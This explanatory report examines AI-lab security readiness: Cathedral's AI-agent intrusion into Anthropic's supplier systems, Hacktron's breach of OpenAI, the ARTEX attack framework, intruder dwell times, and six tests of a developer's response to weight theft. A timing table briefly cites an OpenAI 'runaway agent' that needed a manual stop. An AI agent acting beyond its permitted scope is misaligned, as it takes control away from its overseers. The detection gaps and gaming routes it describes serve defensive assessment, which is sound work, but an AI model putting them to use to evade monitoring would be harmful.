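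Cathedral was taking part in a programme that rewards outside researchers for finding security flaws at Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral's AI agents took under 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

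Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but press accounts of Cathedral's report do not claim that its agents reached weights, and Cathedral had a strong commercial reason to say so if they had.

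TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us". The company said it shut off Cathedral's access the same day, but it isn't clear whether that was the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. It also isn't clear how much of the activity Anthropic missed. Infobae argued that detecting an intrusion isn't the same as stopping it, because the agents still had time to reach salaries and transcripts.

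The rest of the response followed good practice. Anthropic told federal officials, took the affected services offline and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, a security testing company, told TechRadar that Anthropic deserved credit, but that an independent party should verify that the routes were closed.

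The two companies disagree about how much the test matters. Anthropic said that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration thought that if a new company could do this, Chinese attackers would have little difficulty. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought Anthropic could have done much better. Several other researchers called it a basic failure in third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack, according to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*.

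Both sides had money at stake. Cathedral sells security services, and three federal agencies had recently given it contracts. Anthropic had filed to list its shares hours before the story appeared.

The test didn't measure the defences around the weights, but a thief could use what Cathedral reached to prepare to steal them. Salary records and job offers help a thief choose an employee to bribe, and Slack messages may show who works with the weights. An intruder in Slack could also have read any response team's discussions there.

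Another start-up, Hacktron AI, had tested OpenAI in July. Its three researchers got in through the software behind OpenAI's forum for outside developers and reached the company's internal code repository. Infobae reported that this took them less than 72 hours and under $3,000 of AI usage. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. Fixing a reported flaw is much easier than finding an intruder who stays quiet, so the test doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would do the latter.

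### How fast attackers and defenders move

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to break into systems with little human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) attributes the figure to Microsoft's data.

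| Event | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ARTEX intrusions | Under 3 hours | Initial targeting to privileged access |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Under 12 hours | AI agents' work to find routes to internal data |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Under 72 hours | Start of the attempt to internal code |
| OpenAI's runaway agent, 20 September | About 2 hours 50 minutes | First outside contact to a manual stop |
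| OpenAI's repair after Hacktron | 14 hours | Researchers' report to fix |
| Mandiant's median case, 2025 | 14 days | Entry to discovery |
| Mandiant's median espionage case, 2025 | 122 days | Entry to discovery |

An attacker who took three hours to get privileged access and then copied 1 TB at 1 Gbit/s would finish in a little over five hours. A real theft would probably take longer, because an attacker with privileged access to a sales system would still have to find a way into the weight storage.

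The three-hour figure describes the fastest successes. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that one Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or under 5%. In October, attackers also used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they accessed more than 2,250 organisations, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins. iAfrica also reports attempts, with at least 162 confirmed compromises, which fits NDTV Profit's more cautious wording.

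ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and sales tools, and the Cathedral and Hacktron teams also got in through outside suppliers' software. ARTEX's network activity is conspicuous, so a developer that monitors those systems has a good chance of noticing it. Acting in time is harder. According to Soha, the FBI advised victims to save logs and other evidence before revoking stolen credentials, but not to delay urgent containment. Press reports have linked ARTEX to the November intrusion into a CIA system, but IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) notes that the attackers and their method remain unclear.

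The dwell times come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google-owned Mandiant in 2025. The median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14. It was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false identities.

Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and hired it to investigate, so the true median for espionage could be much longer. Criminals who demand a ransom lower the overall median because they announce themselves. The mix of cases also changes each year, and Mandiant (2026) attributed the median's rise to 14 days largely to having more long intrusions in its caseload. For a developer worried about a state intelligence service, the 122-day figure is more relevant, though it is probably too low.

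In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the organisation itself found the first evidence of the intrusion, up from 43% in 2024. Someone else found it in the rest. Kutscher adds that some intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. Half the espionage cases lasted at least 122 days, so a developer with 90-day logs would lack records of at least the first month of each.

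### Six measures another party could check

An outside assessor could test a developer's readiness without relying on its documents. No published standard appears to combine the measures below, and the suggested tests have not been tried on a frontier developer.

| Measure | How to test it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list every copy of a checkpoint, and the share found | Scatter copies of a harmless test model, some renamed or compressed, and ask for a complete list | Search only the places and file sizes it expects the assessor to use |
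| Share of checkpoint reads logged and kept | Read test files by every route, then ask for the log entries months later | Report one overall percentage, which routine training reads dominate |
| Time to cut egress | Send harmless data out by several routes at a random hour, and time the last byte | Have staff waiting; block only the routes under test |
| Time to replace all keys | Try every old key after the developer declares the job finished | Leave awkward keys off the list |
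| Response to a planted fake checkpoint | Read it from an ordinary staff account and time the first human action | Tell staff which one is fake; set an alarm on that file alone |
| Surprise exercise with government contacts | Start a simulated theft at a random hour and time the first call with an official who can act | Warn staff; count a voicemail as contact |

#### Finding the copies

Producing the list quickly is of little use if the list is incomplete. If the assessor hides ten test copies and the developer finds all ten, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the developer would find at least 74% of such copies. To be equally confident that the developer would find at least 95%, the assessor would have to hide 59 copies and the developer would have to find them all.

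For real checkpoints, the assessor can instead have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28, or 50. The two lists together contain 47 different copies, so about three are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both start from the same inventory and it omits a laptop, both will miss the copy on that laptop, and the estimate will be too low.

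#### Counting the logs

The overall percentage of reads logged can be high even when the riskiest reads are missing. Suppose 9,990 of every 10,000 checkpoint reads come from scheduled jobs and ten come from individual accounts. A developer that logs only the scheduled jobs scores 99.9% but has no record of the reads a thief is most likely to make. The assessor should therefore score each route separately, including backups, cloud snapshots and partners' accounts, and report the lowest score. The assessor should also wait before asking for the log entries, to test whether they expire. Given dwell times of nearly 400 days, the request should include reads from more than a year ago, which the assessor can identify with help from the job scheduler's records.

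#### Cutting the connection

The time a developer takes to cut egress should be judged together with the speed of the connection. At 1 Gbit/s, 30 minutes is enough to send 225 GB, more than the 144 GB that a heavily compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model might occupy. If the whole response takes as long as OpenAI's manual stop on 20 September did, the developer would have to cap total egress from weight storage at about 110 Mbit/s to keep a thief below 144 GB. A developer can pass by responding faster or by lowering the cap, so the assessor should check both.

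Testing at a random hour matters because about three quarters of the week falls outside a 40-hour office week. The assessor should repeat the test several times and report the slowest result, since a thief can choose when to act.

#### Replacing the keys

Testing a random sample of old keys is likely to miss the few that still work. Cloudflare missed four of roughly 5,000 credentials, and an assessor who tried a random 100 would have had only about an 8% chance of including at least one of those four. It is better to try every old key, which a script can do quickly, but this still misses any key that was never on the developer's list. The assessor can catch some of those by searching code, configuration files and home directories for secrets and comparing them with the list.

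No developer will replace every production key just to pass a test, but a developer could do the full exercise on a smaller research cluster, then rehearse one part of the main system each month. An estimate from these rehearsals of how long it would take to replace every key in the main system would probably be too low, because the parts depend on each other and a real replacement would have to happen all at once.

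#### Planting a fake checkpoint

A fake checkpoint is also useful outside tests, because nobody has a good reason to read one and so almost every alarm deserves attention. To be convincing, it needs a plausible name, the right size and a place beside the real files. It should contain no useful weights, since a thief may take it.

How often fake checkpoints would catch a thief depends on how the thief chooses what to copy. An intruder who copies three checkpoints at random from a folder of ten, two of them fake, picks at least one fake about 53% of the time. An insider who knows the names of the real ones will avoid the fakes. The developer should therefore tell as few people as possible which checkpoints are fake, and the assessor should also read a real checkpoint when no running job would explain the access, to see whether that raises an alarm too.

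#### Calling the government

In a surprise exercise, two or three people at the company should know the plan so that they can stop the exercise if a real incident begins. The officials' managers need to know too, or an agency might start a real investigation. Besides the time of the call, the assessor should record who decided to cut egress, whether that person had the authority, and whether anyone discussed the theft on company email.

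For all six measures, the developer may choose the assessor, pick the date and publish only good results. A regulator or insurer could reduce this problem by setting the schedule and requiring the developer to publish at least a pass or fail for each measure. The full report should stay confidential, because it would show a thief where the gaps are.

### Exercises so far

The American government's published AI incident exercises have been tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented scenario without touching any systems. CISA held the first in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. The second, in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of the data company Scale AI, simulated an AI security incident in financial services. CISA used both to write its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook.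 Neither appears to have been about the theft of a frontier model's weights.

The Trump administration is working with Cathedral to simulate AI-related attacks, according to Inc. Russia. Cathedral co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer, and he reportedly took part in discussions there about what would happen if a foreign state got access to a leading AI laboratory's research. The simulations' scenarios and results do not appear to be public.

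Banks have gone further than AI developers in testing their readiness. In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, a scheme in which testers study the methods of real attackers and use them against a bank's live systems, while only a small group of the bank's staff knows about the test. Since January 2025, European Union law has required important financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years.

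Cathedral's work at Anthropic had some of the same features: it involved live systems and apparently surprised many staff. But it ran under the rules of a reward programme, and the two companies later argued over what Cathedral had done and disclosed. In a planned test, the developer and the testers would agree beforehand which systems the testers may enter, what they must report and who may publish the results.

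Tabletop exercises are still worth running, partly because they introduce company staff to the officials they would have to call. Those contacts go out of date as officials leave. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so a developer with a 2024 contact list should call every number on it to check that it is current.
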